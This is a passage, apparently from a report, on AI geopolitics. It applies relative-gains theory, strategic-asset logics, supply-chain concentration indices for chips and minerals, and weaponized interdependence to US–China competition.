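| A hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1.5, 3 |
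| A hunts hare | 3, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Each hunter prefers hare whatever the other does, because leaving the other with nothing has become attractive. With these numbers, the change happens once $r$ exceeds a quarter. Concern for relative position could undermine cooperation on testing AI systems in the same way.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and give a good reason to treat their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that they matter much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. How much less depends on the payoffs. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, for example, the game would remain a stag hunt until $r$ exceeded three quarters.

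### What changes with more than two states

Snidal's best-known result is that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose A gives relative position the maximum weight, $r = 1$, and compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. In a world of two states, A values the deal with B at $3 - 5 = -2$ and refuses. If there is a third state, C, which gains nothing, the others' average gain is 2.5, so A values the deal at $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and accepts.

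Refusing also becomes riskier, because if A turns B down, B may make the same deal with C. A then gains nothing while the others gain 4 on average, so it is much worse off than if it had accepted. A state that wants to keep up with the others therefore has good reason to trade with at least one of them.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' arguments. In their debate with Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal offered another proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003) still maintained, in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, that Snidal's result rested on two inaccurate assumptions.

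The example above has an obvious weakness, which is that it uses an average. The United States fears a gain by China more than a gain by the Netherlands, so adding more countries like the Netherlands does little to reassure it. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most, as they do in AI. But the second part of the example doesn't depend on an average. If the United States refuses to sell China something that another country will sell instead, China still gets it and the United States loses the income.

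### Whether force is an option

The formula treats $r$ as a fixed preference. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that it is better to explain states' concern with being ahead by the constraints they face, above all whether they can use force without unacceptable losses.

The same deal, worth 3 to A and 5 to B, can hurt A if B's larger gain would let it seize 4 from A by force. If fighting costs B only 1, B attacks and A ends up with −1, so A should refuse the deal. If fighting costs B 6, B leaves A alone and A keeps its 3. In both cases A cares only about its own final wealth, but in the first it behaves as if it cared about relative gains.

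A government's refusal to trade may therefore reflect a dangerous situation more than a competitive temperament, and a change in the situation could change the policy. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons to care about relative gains.

By Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons should make the United States and China less worried about each other's gains, since either would lose far more in an all-out war than it could win. But they could also use force with smaller losses, through cyberattacks, blockades or a limited war over Taiwan. If AI reduces those losses or makes any of these more likely to succeed, both governments will have more reason to watch which of them gains more from trade. They will have less reason to do so if AI mainly improves defences.

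### The security cost of trading with an adversary

The political scientist Joanne Gowa pointed out that companies and governments weigh trade differently. An exporter considers its profit, but not the harm to its own country if the buyer's country grows stronger and later becomes a threat. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. Even trade in civilian goods can have this effect, because it frees workers and money that the buyer's country can move into its armed forces.

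When the partner is an ally, its extra strength is an advantage, so Gowa's theory predicts more trade between allies than between adversaries. The evidence is mixed. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) noted that earlier studies disagreed on whether alliances increase trade.

Trade in most goods probably weakens a state's security only slightly. Suppose trade in food and clothing brings the United States $3 billion and China $5 billion. If China spent 2 percent of its gain on its armed forces, their budget would grow by $100 million. The United States could almost match that with 3 percent of its own gain, or $90 million, and keep the rest. Banning the trade would prevent the same threat, but it would cost the United States the whole $3 billion.

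This arithmetic doesn't hold when the good has direct military value. A cheap component that makes missiles much more accurate may be worth far more to an army than its price, and the seller's profits may not make up for the harm. A government therefore needs to know which goods to judge by relative gains.

### Which goods are strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that how strategic a good or technology is depends on three factors multiplied together: its importance to the economy or the armed forces, the size of the externalities that companies and individual military services neglect, and how far those externalities favour one nation over its rivals.

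Because the test multiplies three factors, a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Soldiers need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the supply doesn't need national leaders' attention. Basic medical research has large benefits that private companies can't capture, but those benefits spread to rival countries too. A new way of brewing beer might give one country's brewers a lasting lead without changing the balance of power.

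Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which an asset can be strategic.

| Logic | What companies or armed services neglect | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | An early lead that others find hard to overcome | Aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | Benefits that spread through the whole economy or military | Railways |
| Dependency | The risk that a supplier will cut them off | Nitrates in the First World War |

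The cumulative logic applies where producers learn by doing, need huge investments or benefit from economies of scale. In such industries, a government has good reason to care about relative gains, because a rival that wins sales now may be harder to catch later. For example, Chinese defence companies still trailed the leading makers of aircraft engines when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite government support.

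With infrastructure, the main danger is that a country fails to use what it has. Germany had better radar than Britain at first, but its navy had kept the technology from its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar picked them up, but no fighters took off to meet them. Germany could have fixed this without weakening Britain.

Dependence on imports can make even an ordinary commodity strategic. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British navy cut off the supply during the war, and German chemists had to produce a synthetic substitute. In such a case, how much each side gains from trade matters less than which side can do without it.

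All three logics can apply to one good, as they have to oil and chips. They can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against dependence on distant oilfields instead of British mines.

### The American scare over Japan

Governments have often misjudged which technologies are critical. In the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in technology, and government agencies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe found that the people who compiled these lists mostly considered how important a technology was, and seldom whether it needed government help. In 1990 the US government set up a 13-person panel to identify critical technologies, but the panel published no criteria for its choices.

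Poorly chosen categories produced false alarms about American high-tech trade. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a high-tech trade deficit of $2.6 billion, but it had counted whole industries, including makers of scales and cash registers. Counting high-tech products instead turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus. The US government also got Japan and other countries to limit their machine tool exports for five years. Many of these tools were standard models made in several countries, and the limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing America's dependence on Japan.

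Meanwhile, officials missed a real dependency. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to American missiles and rockets, and the existing stock would have run out before a substitute could be found. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

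Some judgements were right. American officials protected supercomputers more than steel, although the steel market was much larger, because supercomputer makers built on experience from each generation, while steelmaking had become easy to copy. Ding and Dafoe present the case as an illustration of their theory rather than proof, because too many other things affected the outcome, including the economic troubles that later weakened Japan's machine tool industry.

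The episode also counts somewhat against Powell's argument. The United States and Japan were allies and very unlikely to fight, yet many Americans watched Japan's gains closely. This supports Grieco's view that concern about relative gains never quite disappears. But some of the worry was about absolute losses. Foreign companies, mostly Japanese, supplied three quarters of the gallium arsenide for certain transistors used in missile guidance and radar, and a cutoff would have hurt the United States regardless of its effect on Japan.

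### What this means for AI

All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that raised productivity across the economy only after decades of further inventions and changes in how factories worked. On this view, a country gains most by getting its companies and armed forces to use AI well. The American military did badly at this with ordinary software in the 1980s, when its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants, and the services fought attempts to agree on a standard.

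If Ding and Dafoe are right about this, much of the AI rivalry is not zero-sum. They also thought dependency was getting too much attention, but they wrote before the boom in AI hardware, and the case for worrying about a few chip suppliers is stronger now than it was in 2021.

They identified a conflict that remains relevant. American companies had about half of the world market for chipmaking machines, so the United States could use China's dependence on them to slow its military progress. But these companies need sales to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. If they lose Chinese customers to European and Japanese competitors, the United States gives up part of its advantage, much as A does when B turns to C.

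The military value of AI products varies widely. Software that guides a weapon has direct military value, so a high $r$ makes sense. A program that schedules hospital appointments has only indirect military value, through the income it creates. Advanced chips are harder to place because the same data centre can train models for both military and civilian uses, so the buyer's use of the chips may matter more than the chips themselves.

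Direct military value does not guarantee a lasting lead. Ding and Dafoe expect that advanced militaries will struggle to stay ahead in uses of AI that build directly on open civilian research, such as recognising objects in reconnaissance images. They think a lead is more likely to last in complex weapons, where engineers have to fit AI into a larger system. A ban on selling technology that builds directly on open research may cost a country income and delay its rival only briefly.

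### Competition for first place

Some governments may want to lead for its own sake. The White House's aim of "global dominance" in AI is partly about rank, which is zero-sum because a country can take first place only if another loses it. Armstrong and Quah (2023), in *Economics for the Global Economic Order*, think the contest between China and the United States has increasingly turned into the single question of who is ahead. They suggest that leaders or citizens simplify the rivalry this way because its complexity is hard to explain at home.

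Caring about rank is slightly different from caring about relative gains. Suppose country A has an economy of 100 and country B one of 90, and each year they can make a deal that adds 3 to A's economy and 5 to B's. If A cares only about staying first, it has no reason to refuse the first four deals. After the fifth, both countries have 115, and a sixth would put B ahead. A country with a high $r$ would have refused the first deal. Competition for rank may therefore leave plenty of room for trade while the leader is far ahead, then become much fiercer as the other country catches up.

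Rank is zero-sum, but competing for it can be negative-sum. Both powers spend money on subsidies and weapons and lose trade, but only one can finish first. Armstrong and Quah argue that the main danger is such "epic fail" outcomes, in which everyone loses although a better result was possible. They hope other countries can steer the two powers away from these outcomes by making cooperation serve each power's own interests, without asking them to agree on much.

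AI also involves several races, which helps because each government can tell its citizens that it is winning one. This is less reassuring to a leader who believes that one race decides all the others.

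## Who depends on whom in AI supply chains

Germany got through the loss of Chilean nitrates because its chemists produced a substitute in time. In AI, too, a country's exposure depends on how many suppliers can provide an input and how long it would take to replace them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) uses a single scale to measure supplier concentration at most steps of the chain, from minerals to AI models.

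### How concentrated each step is

The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, economists square each supplier's market share in percent and add up the squares. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, makes a convenient example because it has only three suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Akimitsu puts the largest share at about 57 percent and the index at 4,174, which means the other two shares must be about 22 and 21 percent:

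$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which here is 2.4. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Because the index squares each supplier's market share, large suppliers account for most of it. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging contributes 8,100 on its own, and even if a single rival held the rest, the index would be only 8,200.

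| Step | What it does | Leading share | Index | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Goes into special-purpose chips and lasers | China, 99% | 9,804 | A few years |
| Leading-edge lithography | Prints the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Probably a decade or more |
| Design software | Lays out a chip's circuits | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Many years |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Makes the processors | Taiwan, 92% | At least 8,464 | Three to five years per factory |
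| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processors | One firm, 57% | 4,174 | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Several years |
| Cloud | Rents out computing power | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | Months for a customer, years for a country |
| Models | Do the work users want | One firm, 19% | About 1,150 | Days to months |

Most of these times are rough estimates. The estimate for factories comes from HSToday's *Semiconductors*, which adds that each factory costs more than $10 billion and needs skilled workers the United States lacks. The shares vary in reliability. Akimitsu took those for memory, packaging, cloud and design software from market researchers, who don't audit the companies' sales. Taiwan's 92 percent comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so the share is probably lower now.

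Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest for models and cloud, where regulators pay most attention, and rises steeply towards the raw materials. This is broadly right, but part of the rise occurs because he counts companies for models and cloud but countries for raw materials. In July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and American models for 33 percent. The concentration index for model use is therefore about 5,400 by country, compared with 1,150 by company. The three leading cloud companies are all American, so the index for cloud is nearly 4,000 or more by country. The country figures matter more in a rivalry between states, and they show high concentration at almost every step.

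### From minerals to models

Akimitsu's 99 percent figure for gallium comes from official American data, and the US Geological Survey's yearly *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) gives the same figure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share of the refining of gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths at over 90 percent. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for motors, wind turbines and robots. For the rare earths used in magnets, the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at about 60 percent of mining, over 90 percent of refining and almost 95 percent of finished magnets. Akimitsu's figures for all rare earths are close to these, at 69 percent of mining and 90 percent of processing.

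AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so losing access to gallium would mainly affect the parts around them, such as power converters and the lasers in optical links. Silicon is made from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth, but China smelts 87 percent of the world's silicon metal. Five companies supply about 90 percent of the polished wafers on which factories print circuits.

Isaacs (2025) told a US Senate committee that the factories also need hundreds of other materials, including light-sensitive chemicals, polishing slurries and gases. Many of the gases are toxic or explosive, and suppliers have to purify them to extraordinary levels, according to ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*. A small impurity can ruin a wafer, so a factory can't switch to another producer of the same gas without testing the new supply first.

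Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs tools that deposit thin layers of material, etch patterns into them and clean the result. Five companies make about 70 percent of this equipment. Worldwide sales of chipmaking machines were $135.1 billion in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). Chip design software comes mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens of Germany. Nvidia, which sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, uses such software to design its processors.

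Chip fabrication is moving to the United States, but slowly. In 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain* that American capacity would triple by 2032. But the American share of world capacity would rise only from 10 to 14 percent, because other countries are building too. Lee (2026) reports in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속* that SEMI expects American spending on equipment for the largest standard wafers to grow from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. New factories also do little to make the United States independent if their chips have to go to Asia for packaging.

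Electricity doesn't fit the index, because the problem is how long it takes to connect supply. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A country can therefore have the chips for a data centre long before it has the power to run them.

### Why a cheap input can stop a factory

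High concentration usually makes people worry about high prices. Akimitsu argues that this is the wrong worry for the minerals in AI hardware. If $C$ is the cost of making a product, $p$ the price of one input and $\theta$ that input's share of the cost, then for small changes

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta$ percent. Epoch AI, a research group Akimitsu cites, estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. If servers become 10 percent more expensive, owning the data centre costs 6 percent more.

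Helium accounts for very little of the cost of a chip. An advanced wafer worth about $15,000 takes roughly $10 of it, according to Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company. If helium became ten times as expensive, the wafer would cost only $90 more, or 0.6 percent. The same is true of specialty gases and chemicals generally. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, values the industry that makes them at roughly $5 billion and the chip industry that relies on them at $1 trillion. If all their prices doubled, chips would cost about half a percent more.

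The most advanced lithography machines need helium to run, and without it a factory loses the whole wafer. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. From 28 February 2026, the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz and damage to plants around the Gulf disrupted supplies. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the effects on chipmakers. Other producers can't quickly replace the lost helium, partly because it travels in special containers that take up to 18 months to make.

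Akimitsu's argument also has a more reassuring implication, which he doesn't develop. A chipmaker that stands to lose a $15,000 wafer for lack of $10 of helium can outbid almost any other buyer, so in a partial shortage other users will run out first. High prices also reward traders who find a way around a ban. In spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA, but chipmakers could afford it. They are in real danger only when a cutoff leaves less than they need at any price, or when very few suppliers can make the purity they require.

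### Ore in the ground and refineries above it

Akimitsu also computed the index separately for each mineral's reserves, mining and refining to find where the concentration comes from. Reserves are the ore that companies could profitably extract at today's prices.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
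| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at every stage for all four. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing. It has only 1.3 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces very little of either. China's position therefore depends largely on processing plants, which other countries could also build.

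Gallium is the clearest case. The world produces about 909 tonnes of it a year, while the bauxite in the ground contains more than a million tonnes. Western countries already refine about a third of the world's alumina from bauxite but recover almost none of the gallium in the ore. To recover it, they would need to add equipment to existing plants rather than open mines. A 2016 study that Akimitsu cites put the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production.

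Chinese gallium was cheaper, so companies haven't expanded production elsewhere. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production in 2013, 2015 and 2016, respectively. An established producer could also bankrupt a new one by cutting its price, so Akimitsu recommends that governments guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output. USGS lists new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but they aren't supplying gallium yet. The IEA found that refining became slightly more concentrated for most minerals in 2025, with rare earths the main exception.

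Some materials are harder to replace. A new mine usually takes more than a decade to go from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction. Magnets made without rare earths are roughly a tenth as strong as the best magnets, and tungsten has no full substitute. Switching to synthetic graphite doesn't help much, because China produces over 90 percent of the battery-grade synthetic kind too. Buyers have had more success avoiding cobalt. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 percent of the electric car market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025.

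The concentration is a choice in the long run, as Akimitsu says, but a refinery that will open in 2030 can't help a government facing a cutoff next month. Stockpiles are probably the best protection in the meantime, especially for gallium, since a year's global supply would fit on a single cargo ship.

### Dependence in each direction

The table lists the main ways China depends on the United States and its partners, and the main ways the United States depends on China and the rest of Asia.

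| Who depends | On what | How much | Substitutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign AI chips | American companies have about ten times as much computing power | Chinese AI chips, made without the best lithography |
| China | Foreign chipmaking machines | About 65% of machines installed in its factories in 2025 | The Chinese share rose from 25% to 35% in a year |
| China | Foreign design software | Three American and German firms have 74% of the world market | Chinese firms compete for part of the rest |
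| United States | Asian fabrication | Taiwan makes most leading-edge processors | New factories in Arizona and elsewhere |
| United States | Chinese minerals | China is a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals most dependent on imports | New projects, mostly at an early stage |
| United States | Chinese components and data-centre equipment | About $45 billion of AI-related imports in 2025 | Down from $55 billion in 2023 |

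Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have improved quickly but unevenly. Their tools reached 35 percent of the equipment installed in China's own chip factories (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Worldwide, Chinese companies had 12.6 percent of the market for polishing tools in 2025, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent for deposition, and 0.2 percent for lithography, and they lost market share in all the main tools for assembly, testing and packaging (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*). American export controls may have helped them where they advanced, as a study covered by Hale concluded (2026, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*).

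An average share of 35 percent overstates China's independence, because a factory needs every type of machine. If Chinese companies supplied all the machines except those for lithography, their share would be very high, but the factory still couldn't print a circuit without a foreign supplier.

The United States relies on China mostly for things that are simpler to make but come in great variety. China remains a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, according to USGS's *Value of U.S. mineral production rose last year* (2026). The United States imports all of its gallium and natural graphite, two of the 16 minerals that *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists as entirely imported. ChinaTechNews' *US wants to beat China in AI* (2026), which retells a Washington Post report, describes how the largest data-centre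 operators import computer hardware, power equipment, and cooling and fire-safety systems. Zhongji InnoLight, a Chinese maker of the optical links that connect servers, gets nearly 60 percent of its business from American customers such as Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. The Pentagon put the company on its list of suppliers linked to the Chinese military in June 2026.

For some of these goods, buyers depend on Chinese suppliers because the alternatives cost more. Morgan Stanley estimates that the materials for Tesla's Optimus 2 robot would cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and $132,000 from others. Tesla could build the robot without China, but would have trouble selling it against a Chinese competitor.

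A cutoff of chips also takes effect more slowly than a cutoff of materials. A Chinese company that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it has, though it falls further behind as its American competitors install newer ones. A factory that runs out of a gas or a metal stops at once. China can therefore do more damage in the first months, but it would need much longer to replace the machines it lacks.

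### What trade statistics miss

Trade statistics record where a product was shipped from, but the supplier's home country or the origin of the product's parts may matter more. Direct sales of American chipmaking machines to China fell by more than 34 percent over the past year to about $2 billion, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which draws on Nikkei Asia. Yet the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Much of the difference probably comes from machines they build in Southeast Asia and from servicing machines they sold earlier. Direct export figures alone therefore greatly understate both China's need for American machines and the companies' need for Chinese customers.

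Counting by company headquarters causes the opposite error. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and buy 95 percent of them from American, European and Japanese companies. But only 68 percent are made or assembled in those regions, as Liang and Wang (2026) report in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, citing a study that SIA published on 9 October 2026. Three days later, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials originate in China, very probably drawing on the same study. That would be at least $1.35 billion a year, which is small, but the cost-share argument shows why the amount spent is a poor measure of the danger. Ruberry also wrote that China possesses about 90 percent of the rare earths needed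 for chips. That figure matches China's share of processing, but China has only about half of the reserves.

Dependence can also pass through several countries. The United States buys some of its gallium from Germany, according to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Germany stopped primary production in 2016, so it must be refining metal from elsewhere or recycling scrap. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the memory in American AI servers, rely heavily on China for materials, parts and equipment. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) describes their efforts to find other sources. SK Hynix also has plants in China and was negotiating equipment licences for them in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*.

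The fall in American data-centre imports from China may be misleading. Taiwan and Vietnam took over much of the business, but a server from Vietnam can still contain Chinese parts. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these parts, partly because a company often knows its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers.

### Free models and shared research

Trade figures don't count the Chinese AI models that American companies download for free. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run and modify the models. DoorDash and Airbnb have found Chinese models good enough for many routine tasks and far cheaper than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. When the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models in July 2026, nearly 300 American companies opposed the idea.

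OpenRouter's 66 percent probably overstates how widely Chinese models are used, because it covers one service whose customers can easily switch to the cheapest model. Large companies often buy directly from an American developer instead. But Chinese organisations also released more leading models than American ones in 2025. Of the 164 that Epoch AI counted, 79 were Chinese and 68 were American.

American companies depend less on these models than on gallium. China can't take back a model that an American company runs on its own servers. If it stopped publishing new ones, users would keep the old version or pay more for an American one. Security is a bigger concern, since a company may not notice a flaw that someone has built into a model. Chinese developers have used American models in the same way, as DeepSeek did with Llama. American security agencies also accuse six Chinese companies,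 including Moonshot, of training on American models without permission.

Researchers are harder to replace than models, partly because a new specialist needs years of training. The many joint papers show how closely the two countries' scientists work together, but not how much either side would lose by stopping. Both could still read each other's published work, but they would lose the unpublished know-how that researchers share while working together or take with them when they move. Since most of the AI scientists who move to either country come from the other, a government that closes its border to its rival's researchers loses its largest foreign source of AI scientists.

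## How dependence becomes a means of pressure

A country that gains from trade has something to lose if the trade stops. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of power on this point in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). If a country gains 50 from trading with a partner, it should be willing to give up almost 50 to keep the trade going, so the gain limits what the partner can demand by threatening to stop.

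Such a threat is most useful to a partner that has little to lose itself. In the earlier example of servers and software, each country's real income is 100 with trade and 50 without it, so each could threaten the other with the same loss. Once China gets better at making software and a package takes its workers 2.5 hours, American income is 71 with trade and 50 without it, while China's is 141 either way. The United States then gains less from trade than before, but only it would lose income if trade stopped.

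Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in south-eastern Europe during the 1930s. Ending this trade would have cost those countries much of their foreign income, while Germany would have lost only a small part of its trade. Hirschman thought small countries should avoid trading too much with any one great power, and he devised a concentration index, an ancestor of the HHI, to measure the danger. Other economists rarely cited Hirschman's book at the time, as Eichengreen notes in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it has since become a founding text of "geoeconomics", the study of how states use trade and finance for political ends.

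How long a cutoff hurts also matters. *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterwards. Suppose losing a supplier costs each of two countries $10 billion in the first year. One reopens an old plant and by the third year loses only $1 billion a year, while the other has no plant and still loses $8 billion. The two countries were equally sensitive, but the second is more vulnerable, so the supplier can keep up more pressure on it over time.

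In these terms, American dependence on Chinese gallium is mostly sensitivity, while Chinese dependence on the most advanced lithography machines is mostly vulnerability.

### How networks form hubs

Hirschman mainly considered pairs of trading countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, consider whole networks, such as the one banks use to send each other payment instructions. They argue that companies looking for efficiency tend to create hubs that carry most of the traffic, and that governments can later use these hubs for coercion.

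Hubs grow because newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections, and because many services become more useful as more people use them. Hubs also learn from the traffic they handle, which gives others another reason to connect. Once a hub is established, a rival can't displace it just by being better, because many users would have to move at the same time.

SWIFT, the main messaging service for international payments, is a good example. In the 1970s a large New York bank, now Citibank, developed its own messaging system. European banks and some of its American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries, carried 6.5 billion messages a year, and had become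 a hub that nearly all the banks depended on.

Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. SWIFT's growth supports Farrell and Newman's view that imbalances can instead increase for decades. This doesn't happen in every market. The world depends heavily on oil, for example, but so many countries sell it that no single seller can easily cut off a buyer.

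A government can use a hub to apply pressure only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and the laws and agencies to direct it. The European Union (EU) had legal authority over SWIFT, but it had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, and it could act only when its member states agreed. When several governments have authority over a hub, they may have to work together, as with the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes using American technology.

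### Denying access and gathering information

Governments can use a hub to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Governments can also use a hub to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else.

The United States has used SWIFT for both. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. American investigators then secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money. European politicians protested when this became public, but European governments mostly accepted the programme because the United States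 shared what it found.

In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The other side could use the ban to harm Iran and could also offer to lift it. This fits the definition of weaponized interdependence in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), which is using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The EU objected, but SWIFT disconnected major Iranian institutions again.

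The United States used the internet mostly to gather information. It had few legal tools for making technology companies cut off foreign users, and it believed that an open internet served its interests. But much of the world's data passed through American companies and cables, and US intelligence agencies made full use of this access. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us".

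AI inputs also differ in whether suppliers can cut off buyers and monitor what they do. China can cut off gallium exports but learns little from its sales about how buyers use the metal. A cloud company can stop serving a customer and see how much computing power the customer uses. A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off the people who downloaded them or see how much computing power they use.

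### Comply or refuse

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, analyse these threats with a mathematical model. They call a state that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships a hegemon, and they treat both the United States and China as examples. A hegemon has no legal authority over most foreign companies and governments, so they obey only if refusing would cost them more. In a second paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), they write the condition for obeying as

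$$V - T \geq V^{o}$$

Here $V$ is what the target earns with access to the hegemon's goods, $T$ is the cost of meeting the demand, and $V^{o}$ is what the target would earn if it refused and lost access.

Suppose a chipmaker in a third country would earn 100 with American machines and 40 without them. To keep the machines, it would accept any American demand that costs it up to 60. If the United States told it to stop selling to China, it would comply if those sales were worth 30 but refuse if they were worth 70.

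The hegemon can increase its power by making its goods more valuable or by making refusal more painful. It could make refusal more painful by threatening several relationships at once, which Clayton and colleagues call a joint threat. If the United States also threatened to block the chipmaker's dollar payments, the company might earn only 10 after refusing, so the United States could demand up to 90.

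Joint threats can also create value by making promises more credible. Suppose a poor country wants a loan from China and also trades with it. As in the story of Bill and Rose, the country compares the value of staying honest with what it could gain by cheating once.

| | Staying honest | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 6 | 10 |
| Trade | 12 | 5 |
| Both together | 18 | 15 |

Nobody would make the loan on its own, because the borrower would do better by defaulting. But if China would end both the loan and the trade after any cheating, the borrower does better by repaying. The borrower gains a loan it couldn't otherwise get, and China can ask for political concessions that reduce the borrower's payoff by up to 3 without giving it a reason to default. The borrower then has 15, compared with 12 from trade alone. Clayton and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how China's Belt and Road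 Initiative, a lending programme for developing countries, can increase both borrowing and Chinese influence.

A demand can also affect countries that the hegemon can't pressure directly. The United States pushed European companies to stop using telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei. Each European company considered only its own cost of switching. But in the model, such equipment becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so each company that gives it up makes it less attractive to companies elsewhere. The United States could therefore gain much more from a company's decision than the company lost.

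### Why power rises steeply near full control

How much a hegemon can demand depends on how well the target can manage without it. Economists often estimate this with a constant elasticity of substitution model, in which buyers use a mix of similar products and shift towards the cheaper ones. The elasticity, $\sigma$, measures how easily they shift. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales volume by about 2 percent.

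If $p_k$ is supplier $k$'s price and $a_k$ reflects how much buyers like its product, the cost $P$ of one unit of the mix is given by

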